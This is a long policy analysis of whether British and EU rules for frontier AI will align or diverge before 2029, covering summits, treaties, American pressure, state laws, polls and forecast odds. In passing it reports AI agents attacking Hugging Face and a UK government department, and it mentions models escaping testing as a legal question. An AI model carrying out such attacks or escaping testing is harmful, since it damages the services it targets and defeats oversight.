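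The US government does negotiate on narrower questions. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that American and Chinese officials would discuss how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The United States might therefore accept a Compact limited to incident warnings and testing methods, even though it did not accept a general set of "guardrails".

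### How the EU has responded

The Commission wanted global rules before Burnham proposed any. In September its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said they were "really necessary", according to Calea Europeană's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*. Later that month she said the EU would keep seeking an international agreement despite American opposition and keep applying its own rules in the meantime, the Armenian news site Mitk reported. The Commission therefore has no reason to oppose the Compact, but it does not appear to have responded to it publicly by early December.

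European leaders have also signed a statement, launched by Finland and Norway on 21 September, that calls for mandatory testing before release, shared incident reporting and work towards an international institution. The signatories listed in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) include Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. Britain, France, the United States and China were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

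According to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026), Burnham preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, and some of the absent countries may have wanted to launch their own text. France launched one, President Macron's Paris Call, on 9 November. The first six states to sign it were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). Neither Britain nor the EU was among them, although Burnham had joined the online meeting.

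Three overlapping texts in ten weeks suggest that European governments agree about the risks but compete over who should lead. The three texts could be merged, since the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, has said he would be very happy for Britain's G20 presidency to take up the subject, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. EU leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. That would be a natural time to back the Compact or ask for changes.

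AISI's standards may do more to align British and EU practice than the leaders' declaration. If the institute and the AI Office test for the same dangers in the same way, a developer can prepare one set of evidence for both. The Commission could refer to the tests when it next revises the Code of Practice, and British officials could use them without a statute. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, similarly called for closer exchanges on risk assessment and added that states could still supervise models differently, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

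### The Council of Europe convention

Britain and the EU both signed a binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, when it opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The United States, Israel, Norway and five smaller European states signed the treaty on the same day, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025.

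Ratification has been much slower. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and too few had done so by the end of 2025. Britain does not appear to have ratified it since.

The convention requires states to make sure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have AI risks assessed and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. These duties apply fully to public authorities, but each state can choose how to deal with private companies. The convention also exempts national security and most research on unreleased systems.

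It would therefore do little about an unreleased frontier model. Ratification changes almost nothing for the EU, because it plans to carry out the convention through the AI Act and other existing laws. For Britain, ratification would strengthen the case for the kind of bill that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants. But Business Quarter reported that the government's reply to that committee, published on 20 November, stressed the role of existing regulators. Ministers could use the same argument to ratify without a new act.

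### American pressure on Britain and the EU

Since early 2025, President Trump has threatened to retaliate against EU fines on American technology companies. Portfolio's *Indul a nagy brüsszeli AI-hadjárat* (2025) reported the threat in the week that the Commission dropped its proposed AI liability directive. Virkkunen insisted that Europe was cutting red tape for its own reasons. In August 2025, Trump threatened new tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American firms. In September 2026 his ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said the United States would not let Europe regulate American companies so heavily that they could not beat China, according to Calea Europeană.

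So far the pressure has not stopped the EU from enforcing its digital laws. The Commission fined X in December 2025, after the tariff threat, and began enforcing the AI Act against American developers in August 2026. It may have imposed smaller fines or pursued cases more slowly because of the pressure, but outsiders cannot easily check that.

The United States has also put pressure on Britain. In December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement the two countries had signed three months earlier, reportedly out of frustration with British positions on digital taxes and food standards. Britain has since moved closer to the United States through the AI partnership Burnham announced in September. Under it, a British defence taskforce and the Pentagon's AI office are to develop systems that work together, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with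 US*.

The same American pressure is likely to make British and EU regulation diverge, because the EU already has a law covering frontier models and Britain does not. To satisfy the US government, the EU would have to amend that law, which its Parliament and governments recently reopened without changing the rules for frontier models. Britain would only have to continue not legislating, which requires no vote.

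The United States may bring Britain and the EU closer on supply chains. In November Britain signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration, which commits its members to protect AI technology and the infrastructure it depends on. The European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands were expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). But the declaration deals with smuggling, theft and dependence on unreliable suppliers, and does not require members to make developers test their models.

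On 29 September Trump and the heads of six US technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for AI risk. The Associated Press reported that the companies would police themselves. British ministers could cite the accord as a reason to wait, since many of the same companies have now promised outside scrutiny in the United States. The accord would not satisfy the EU's AI Office, which needs evidence about particular models.

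### What an American law would change

American states have gone further than the federal government. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state's governor and legislature rewrote to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

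| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the voluntary Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
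| Power for officials to test models | No | No | Yes |

Illinois legislators have also taken up frontier safety, but the state's best-known AI law, in force since January 2026, covers employment. It prohibits employers from using AI that discriminates and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. The law is closer to the EU's delayed high-risk rules than to its rules on models.

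New York copied much of California's approach to regulating frontier AI, partly so that companies would not face two different systems, which shows how common rules can spread without a treaty. Britain could do the same with little diplomatic risk, since American developers already comply with these rules and Washington could hardly call them anti-American. But copying the Californian law would not give Britain the European Commission's power to examine a model, so it would only partly align British law with the EU's.

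A federal law could strengthen these rules or override them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and asked for proposals for a federal law to override them. Three months earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a much stricter bill. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in federal testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations.

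Bills that the old Congress has not passed will lapse when the Congress elected in November 2026 first meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. AI companies spent heavily on the elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, while the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a larger group that opposes strict state rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed principles for legislation in November, including risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

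Britain and the EU have followed an American statute before, in tax law. In 2010 Congress required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans. European governments, including Britain's, changed their laws so that their banks could comply. They then wanted similar information about their own taxpayers, and in 2014 the G20 endorsed a common reporting standard based largely on the American system. Britain and the EU adopted the standard, but the United States never did.

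Frontier AI could follow a similar path. If Congress required developers to let a federal body test their models and to report incidents within three days, the largest developers would have to comply, because they are American. Parliament could then pass a short act to accept the American tests and request copies of the reports, and Britain could use its G20 presidency to promote the same format elsewhere. The Commission could accept much of the same evidence under Article 55 and raise its computation threshold to the American figure by delegated act. An American regulator could also order a pause in training in California, which neither London nor Brussels can easily do.

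This depends on a demanding statute. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with voluntary standards, Britain might copy those to please Washington while the EU kept Article 55. A strict American law could also divide Britain and the EU if it stopped developers from showing sensitive test results to foreign governments, or allowed this only for close security partners. Britain would probably qualify as such a partner before the EU's AI Office did.

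### Testing the Brussels effect

Anu Bradford gives five conditions for the "Brussels effect", the worldwide spread of EU rules through company practice. The EU market must be too large for companies to abandon, the EU must be able to enforce its rules, and those rules must be stricter than rules elsewhere. The EU must also regulate things that are hard to move out of its reach, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to make a separate version of their product for Europe.

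The last condition is the one that fails most often in technology, as these cases show.

| Case | What the company did | Worldwide effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone chargers | Apple put the USB-C port that EU law would require on all new iPhones in 2023 | Yes |
| Data protection, Microsoft | Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's 2018 privacy law to customers everywhere | Yes |
| Data protection, Facebook | Facebook moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms to its American ones in 2018 | No |
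| Google's Bard chatbot | Google opened it to users in Britain in March 2023 and to users in the EU that July | No, a European delay |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot | Anthropic launched it in Britain in July 2023 and in the EU in May 2024 | No, a European delay |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 | Meta's 2024 licence withheld the models that can process images from people and companies based in the EU | No, Britain got the models |

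A company can give users in Paris different terms from users in London with a few lines of code, whereas making phones with a different port for each continent requires separate parts and packaging. The Meta case is the clearest example of a company treating Britain and the EU differently over a model. Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation while it was in dispute with regulators over training on Europeans' posts. The AI Act's duties on models did not yet apply in any of these cases, so privacy and competition rules explain the delays better than frontier AI law does. Britain kept a privacy law much like the EU's after Brexit but still received some products earlier, which suggests that enforcement mattered as well as the text of the law.

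Frontier safety duties are partly different, because some of them apply before a model goes on sale. A developer that trains one model for the whole world will usually test it once, and stronger security around its weights protects every customer. On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay the next stage of work on its latest model by six weeks to improve safety, according to an Associated Press story carried by WSOC-TV. The delay applied to British and French users alike. If EU law caused such a decision, Britain would benefit without legislating.

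EU duties to report to officials or give them access do not spread to Britain in the same way. A developer can report an incident to the Commission without telling the British government, or give the Commission access that it refuses AISI. The reverse happened before August 2026, when AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos and the AI Office had not. The Brussels effect may therefore make models in Britain safer while leaving the British government less informed about them than the Commission.

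Even where developers behave the same way everywhere, it is hard to show that the EU caused it. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, which Britain organised with South Korea, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Several had done so before the EU finished its Code, which asks for a similar document. The Code turned existing practice into something the Commission can check, so its main effect may be to stop companies from abandoning their promises when competition gets tougher. A good test would be whether any signatory weakens its safety process for models sold only outside Europe, but no such case appears to be publicly known.

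### What companies ask governments for

Not all developers lobby for one global standard. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. Mistral still signed the Code. The Digital Omnibus later gave the companies most of what they wanted on high-risk systems and nothing on general-purpose models. The survival of the model duties is a little more impressive because at least one powerful group had asked for relief from them before the Omnibus was proposed.

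Companies are more willing to join agreements that carry no penalties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the ten companies that signed the Paris Call, but Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list that Sabah published. The signatories promised to disclose known risks and build ways to shut down their models. Evaluation results are to go into a public directory unless they are sensitive. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the text lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). According to Libnanews, the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

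A promise like this can still bring British and EU practice closer together, because a shutdown mechanism built into a model works in both places. It could also help British ministers argue that a law is unnecessary. Companies therefore tend to encourage alignment in practice while, in Britain at least, making legal alignment less likely. That could change if the American states keep adding rules, because a developer that must already comply with several laws gains more from a single standard, even a strict one.

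### What voters want

Polls in Britain have found large majorities for AI regulation, and surveys across Europe also show support. But their questions differ too much to tell which public supports it more strongly.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 adults in Britain | Whether developers should have to prove their systems are safe before release | 87% in favour |
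| The same poll | The same sample | Whether to outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour |
| Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes, late 2024 | 3,513 people in the UK | What would make people more comfortable with AI | 72% said laws and regulation |
| Eurobarometer, spring 2024 | About 26,000 people in all 27 EU countries | Whether AI at work needs careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency | 84% agreed |
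| Pew Research Center, early 2025 | More than 28,000 adults in 25 countries, including Britain and nine EU members | Whether people trust the EU, the United States or China to regulate AI effectively | Medians of 53%, 37% and 27% |

The British 87% and the European 84% come from different questions, so they do not show that the two publics want the same thing. The British question was about a legal duty on developers before release, while the European one was about "careful management" in the workplace, which an employer could provide without any new law. Someone who wants their boss to explain an AI scheduling tool may have no opinion about testing models for cyberattack skills.

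Even within the YouGov poll, support was 27 percentage points lower when the question was about banning a type of AI rather than proving safety. People also tend to agree with statements that sound reasonable, so a yes-or-no question about safety will usually get a higher figure than one that asks them to choose from a list, as the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey did. ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, sponsored the YouGov poll and decided which questions to pay for. That does not make YouGov's sampling unreliable.

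None of these questions included the possible downsides of a law for the people answering. A more useful poll would ask the same question in Britain, France, Germany and Poland in the same week. It could ask, for example, whether the government should be able to block an AI model that fails a safety test, even if people in other countries would get the model months earlier. Pew did ask the same question in every country, but it was about trust in regulators, and people can trust the EU to regulate AI well without wanting their own country to copy it.

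All these surveys also took place before AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and before the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, so opinion may have hardened since. The Straits Times reported that Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown as an issue since he took office in July. But the issues a prime minister hears about may not be the ones that decide votes.

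If politicians acted on these majorities, Britain would pass a law and the EU would keep the one it has, which would make their rules more alike. But the British government was postponing its bill in early 2025 even though most people in Britain already supported safety rules. Voters can favour a law and still choose a party because of taxes, hospitals or immigration. Public opinion will probably matter most after a serious incident, when ministers would have to explain any failure to act.

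France elects a president in April 2027 and Italy must hold a general election by the end of that year, so two of the EU's largest governments could change before the Manchester summit. A new French president who wanted looser rules for Mistral could ask the Commission to propose another amendment to the AI Act, but it would need the support of a majority of the other governments and the European Parliament. Britain does not have to hold an election until August 2029, and a government with a Commons majority can change AI policy on its own.

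## Which events would show divergence and which alignment

Before the British election of 2029, about a dozen events will give evidence on whether British and EU rules for frontier AI are becoming more alike. Some have fixed dates, while others, such as the first EU fine on a model developer, have only estimated ones.

If the Commission punishes a developer for poor safety work while Britain still has no comparable law, the gap between the two legal systems will grow. EU regulation will work much like the voluntary British approach if the Commission never uses its powers, so alignment does not necessarily mean success. In the table, "alignment" means legal alignment unless an entry refers to practice.

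### Events from January 2027 to August 2029

| When | Event | Would point to alignment | Would point to divergence | Could it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 18 January 2027 | Government reply to the business committee | A consultation on compulsory model access or a new regulator | A defence of the voluntary approach | Easily, since a reply binds nobody |
| Early 2027, probably | The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill becomes law | Ministers use the clause on AI agents to make developers test models or report incidents | Ministers leave the clause unused | The act only through another act, rules made under it more easily |
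| Spring 2027 to spring 2028 | Next King's Speech | A bill that places safety duties on frontier developers | No such bill | Yes, until the bill passes |
| First half of 2027, estimated | First formal EU proceedings against a model developer | No case by the end of 2027 | A case about the safety duties in Article 55 | Yes, the Commission can close a case |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties reach models on sale before August 2025 | Developers improve or retire old models everywhere (alignment in practice) | Developers withdraw old models only from the EU | Yes, by a company decision |
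| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit in Manchester | A compact with specific actions and a deadline, which Britain then puts into law | General principles, or no agreement | Easily, since a G20 declaration is not binding |
| 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | EU duties on high-risk systems begin | Another delay | The duties begin on time | A delay is easier before the duties begin than afterwards |
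| Late 2028 to mid-2029, estimated | First EU decision and fine against a model developer | The Commission closes its cases without a fine or binding promises | A fine for breaking the safety duties | Yes, the EU courts can cancel it |
| Spring 2029 at the earliest, estimated | First court ruling on the model rules | The court leaves unreleased models outside the Act | The court accepts that the Act covers escapes from testing | Only through an appeal, a later ruling or a new law |
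| By August 2029 | British general election | The winner keeps a frontier AI law, or promises one and passes it | The winner repeals the law, or leaves Britain without one | Yes, but a law that survives a change of government is harder to remove |

The timing of the next King's Speech matters because the business committee asked for a bill in the next session of Parliament. The present session opened on 13 May 2026 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Sessions often last about a year, but the previous one began in July 2024 and lasted almost 22 months. If this one is as long, the next King's Speech will come in March 2028, and a new bill will have about 17 months before the last possible election date. Ministers could therefore delay a bill by a year without refusing to legislate.

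The first court ruling may come just as late. Zalando, a German online retailer, challenged its status under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in June 2023. The EU's General Court ruled against it about 26 months later, in September 2025. At that pace, an AI developer that sued over a request for information in January 2027 would get a ruling in March 2029. A challenge to a fine imposed in late 2028 would last until about the start of 2031, so a court could probably still overturn any pre-election fine when Britain votes.

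The same platform law also gives a rough idea of how often EU proceedings end in fines. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counted more than a dozen proceedings and 20 preliminary findings of a breach since April 2023, but only three companies fined: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). That is fewer than one fine for every four proceedings, though many were still open. The Commission had also just closed a case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised improvements. Critics call this record timid. The Commission replies that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services rather than fines for their own sake.

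The Commission first fined X, the only American company among the three, and later fined Chinese retailers. American pressure might explain why the later fines fell on Chinese companies, but three cases are too few to tell. For frontier AI, it will matter which company the Commission fines and for what. A fine on a small developer for failing to publish a summary of its training data would show that the Commission can finish a case, but it would give little evidence of whether the Commission will enforce the safety duties against OpenAI or Google.

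### How much an event can tell

An event is good evidence of divergence or alignment only if it is much more likely under one than the other. Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence is weak evidence for either. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill. A backbench MP can introduce such a bill whether or not the government plans to legislate.

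The effect of an event on the odds follows a simple rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the event under alignment ÷ chance of the event under divergence)

The percentages in this example are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks at the end of 2026 that alignment and divergence are equally likely by the end of 2029, so the odds are 1 to 1. They give Parliament a 60% chance of passing an act with compulsory model access by the end of 2028 if alignment is coming, and a 20% chance if divergence is. If Parliament passes the act, their odds of alignment rise to 3 to 1 (60 divided by 20), a probability of 75%.

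| Event (illustrative numbers) | Chance under alignment | Chance under divergence | Odds of alignment if it happens | Odds of alignment if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British act with compulsory model access | 60% | 20% | 3 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| Signed Manchester Compact | 50% | 40% | 1.25 to 1 | 1 to 1.2 |

The 60% estimate isn't higher because the EU could also bring about alignment by cutting its own duties, without a British act. The 20% estimate is above zero because Britain and the EU could still diverge after a British act passed, if it covered only testing and lacked the EU's other safety duties, or if a later government repealed it.

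A signed compact raises the probability of alignment only from 50% to about 56%, because governments can sign general principles whether or not they plan to legislate. A compact that committed every member to compulsory testing by a fixed date would be much better evidence, though it would be unlikely under either alignment or divergence. If it had a 30% chance under alignment and a 5% chance under divergence, it would move the odds of alignment from even to 6 to 1.

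In the example, the absence of a British act by the end of 2028 also counts as evidence, and lowers the odds of alignment to 1 to 2, a 33% chance. But multiplying the effects of the act and the compact would be a mistake, because they aren't independent. Burnham wants international agreement before a British law, so a compact could help cause an act.

In spring 2026, ministers answered a Lords report on AI and copyright. According to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, the reply confirmed a position that the government had already set out in March. It offered to develop "best practice" on transparency about training data, where the committee's chair wanted a legal requirement. If the government's January reply on frontier AI is similar, it will reveal little, because such an answer would be likely under both divergence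 and alignment. A promise to consult on a regulator would be surprising and much more informative.

### Published forecasts

Few people have published numerical forecasts of these events. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, the question *Will the EU AI Act lead to an enforcement action* stood at 63% in a copy from 9 May 2026. It would resolve yes if EU or national authorities publicly announced formal action against a leading model developer during 2026. A formal request for information counted, so the requests the Commission has since confirmed seem to qualify. Someone who read only the title might have expected an investigation or a fine. The market was also very small, so its 63% is weak evidence of what well-informed people believed.

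*Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) opened on the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2023. The final forecast from its 92 forecasters was 99%, and Metaculus resolved it as yes in July 2024. The European Parliament and the member states had approved the Act by then, so the final forecast shows little foresight. An older question on when the Act would pass (Metaculus, 2021) stayed open until 21 May 2024.

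Nobody appears to have published a probability for a British frontier AI act or for the first fine on a model developer. In a two-round survey in mid-2024, European policymakers, researchers and campaigners agreed that the durability of AI regulation would depend more on how authorities implement and enforce it than on its technical details or scope. They also saw a gap between the policies they wanted and the ones they thought likely.

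### Where the evidence conflicts

In Britain, what ministers say about AI does not match the law. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, said any mention of an AI bill was "conspicuously absent" from the King's Speech of May 2026. Six months later, Burnham warned MPs of a tipping point.

Prime Minister Burnham's warnings about danger are weak evidence that a law is coming. He would give them if he were preparing legislation, but also if he wanted other governments to act first, and what he told MPs fits the second explanation.

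The cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions is a better guide, because ministers had to choose a response quickly. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham ordered an investigation and a review of every department's cyber defences. The government also promised to amend the cyber security bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services. None of these measures concerns the companies that build the models, although a duty on developers would take longer to prepare.

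Ministers will probably face the same choice again before 2029. Burnham said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, IBTimes UK reported. The centre has said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to Cyprus Mail. Another attack would not by itself be evidence of divergence or alignment. A new duty on developers in the weeks after it would suggest alignment, while more spending on defence would continue Britain's present approach.

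The EU has a law but has enforced little of it so far, and the law may be weaker than it looks. Developers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents", which the Act defines as those that cause death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that, of these harms, only harm to property could plausibly describe the July attack on Hugging Face. "Property" seems to mean physical objects here, and the attack damaged none, so OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report it.

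Henna Virkkunen, by contrast, treats such reports as compulsory. OpenAI and Anthropic did report incidents, but they may have been keeping a voluntary promise, since both have signed the Code of Practice, which asks for reports of serious cybersecurity breaches. If LawAI is right, British and EU law on attacks by AI agents are closer than they first appear. A court could still decide that the Act protects data and computer services as well as objects.

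If the EU has opened no proceedings by early December, that would be very weak evidence about enforcement, because the first case under the platform law took about as long to open. If it still has opened none by the end of 2027, the evidence would be much stronger, especially if the AI Office has not formally evaluated a model either. The lack of a fine would remain weak evidence until about the middle of 2029.

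### Four futures

A British law with duties close to the EU's would probably begin with a consultation in early 2027 and a bill in the next King's Speech. If that speech came in spring 2027 and the bill took a year to pass, a regulator would have a little over a year to start work before the latest possible election date. If the speech came in March 2028, the regulator might hardly exist by that date, and a new government could easily abandon it. Legal alignment would be secure only once the next government had kept the law and the EU had kept its own rules.

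Britain could also align with the EU through a deal on frontier AI. The King's Speech of 2026 announced a European Partnership Bill, which Lewis Silkin describes as a way to implement present and future agreements with the EU. If the two sides agreed common rules on frontier models, the bill might give Parliament a way to adopt them. But the subjects announced for the bill are electricity, emissions trading, and food and drink. Burnham's office presented the package he agreed in Brussels on 20 November as a way to cut costs, hold down prices and create opportunities for young people. Formal talks on AI rules would be the first sign of a change.

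The EU could retreat towards voluntary rules with or without a new law. Without one, the Commission might open no case against a major developer in 2027 and accept informal assurances about containing AI agents. It might also raise the computation threshold so far that few models remained under the safety duties in Article 55. To remove those duties altogether, the EU would have to amend the Act. If the amendment moved as fast as the Digital Omnibus, the Commission would need to propose it by about August 2028 for Parliament to vote before it stops work for the June 2029 European elections. A proposal to weaken Article 55 would be much stronger evidence of retreat than another delay to the rules for hiring software.

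In a third future, British and EU laws stay different but developers behave the same way in both places. AISI would publish testing standards, the AI Office would accept the same tests, and developers would send their incident reports to both. Ministers could start by including cooperation on model access, safety assessments and incident reporting in their aims for the G20, as the business committee wants, according to the Society for Computers & Law. The committee has also asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention in 2027.

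This future would be hard to recognise from outside because companies and officials keep most test results and incident reports confidential. Outsiders would have to rely on release dates in London and Paris, published safety policies, and AISI's statements about which models it has tested. This future could also end as suddenly as AISI's access to American models did in autumn 2026.

The outcome that requires the fewest new decisions from the British government is one where the EU enforces its rules and Britain's stay voluntary. In that scenario, the Commission would open proceedings against a developer in 2027, send it preliminary findings in 2028 and impose a fine in late 2028 or 2029. Britain would pass the cyber security bill, host a summit that agreed general principles, and reach the next general election without a frontier AI act. Developers would then have reason to treat the two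 jurisdictions differently, for example by giving the EU's AI Office information that they withheld from Britain's AISI, or by releasing a model in Britain months before releasing it in France.

That difference would count as lasting divergence only if it survived the British election and American pressure on the EU. The fine could severely test whether it does. Lawfare calculates that the maximum for a company like Alphabet, Google's owner, would exceed €9 billion, more than 16 times the largest of the three platform fines. Even a much smaller fine on an American developer would be the clearest sign yet that the EU enforces its safety duties, but it could also lead the EU to start retreating from them if the US responded with tariffs.
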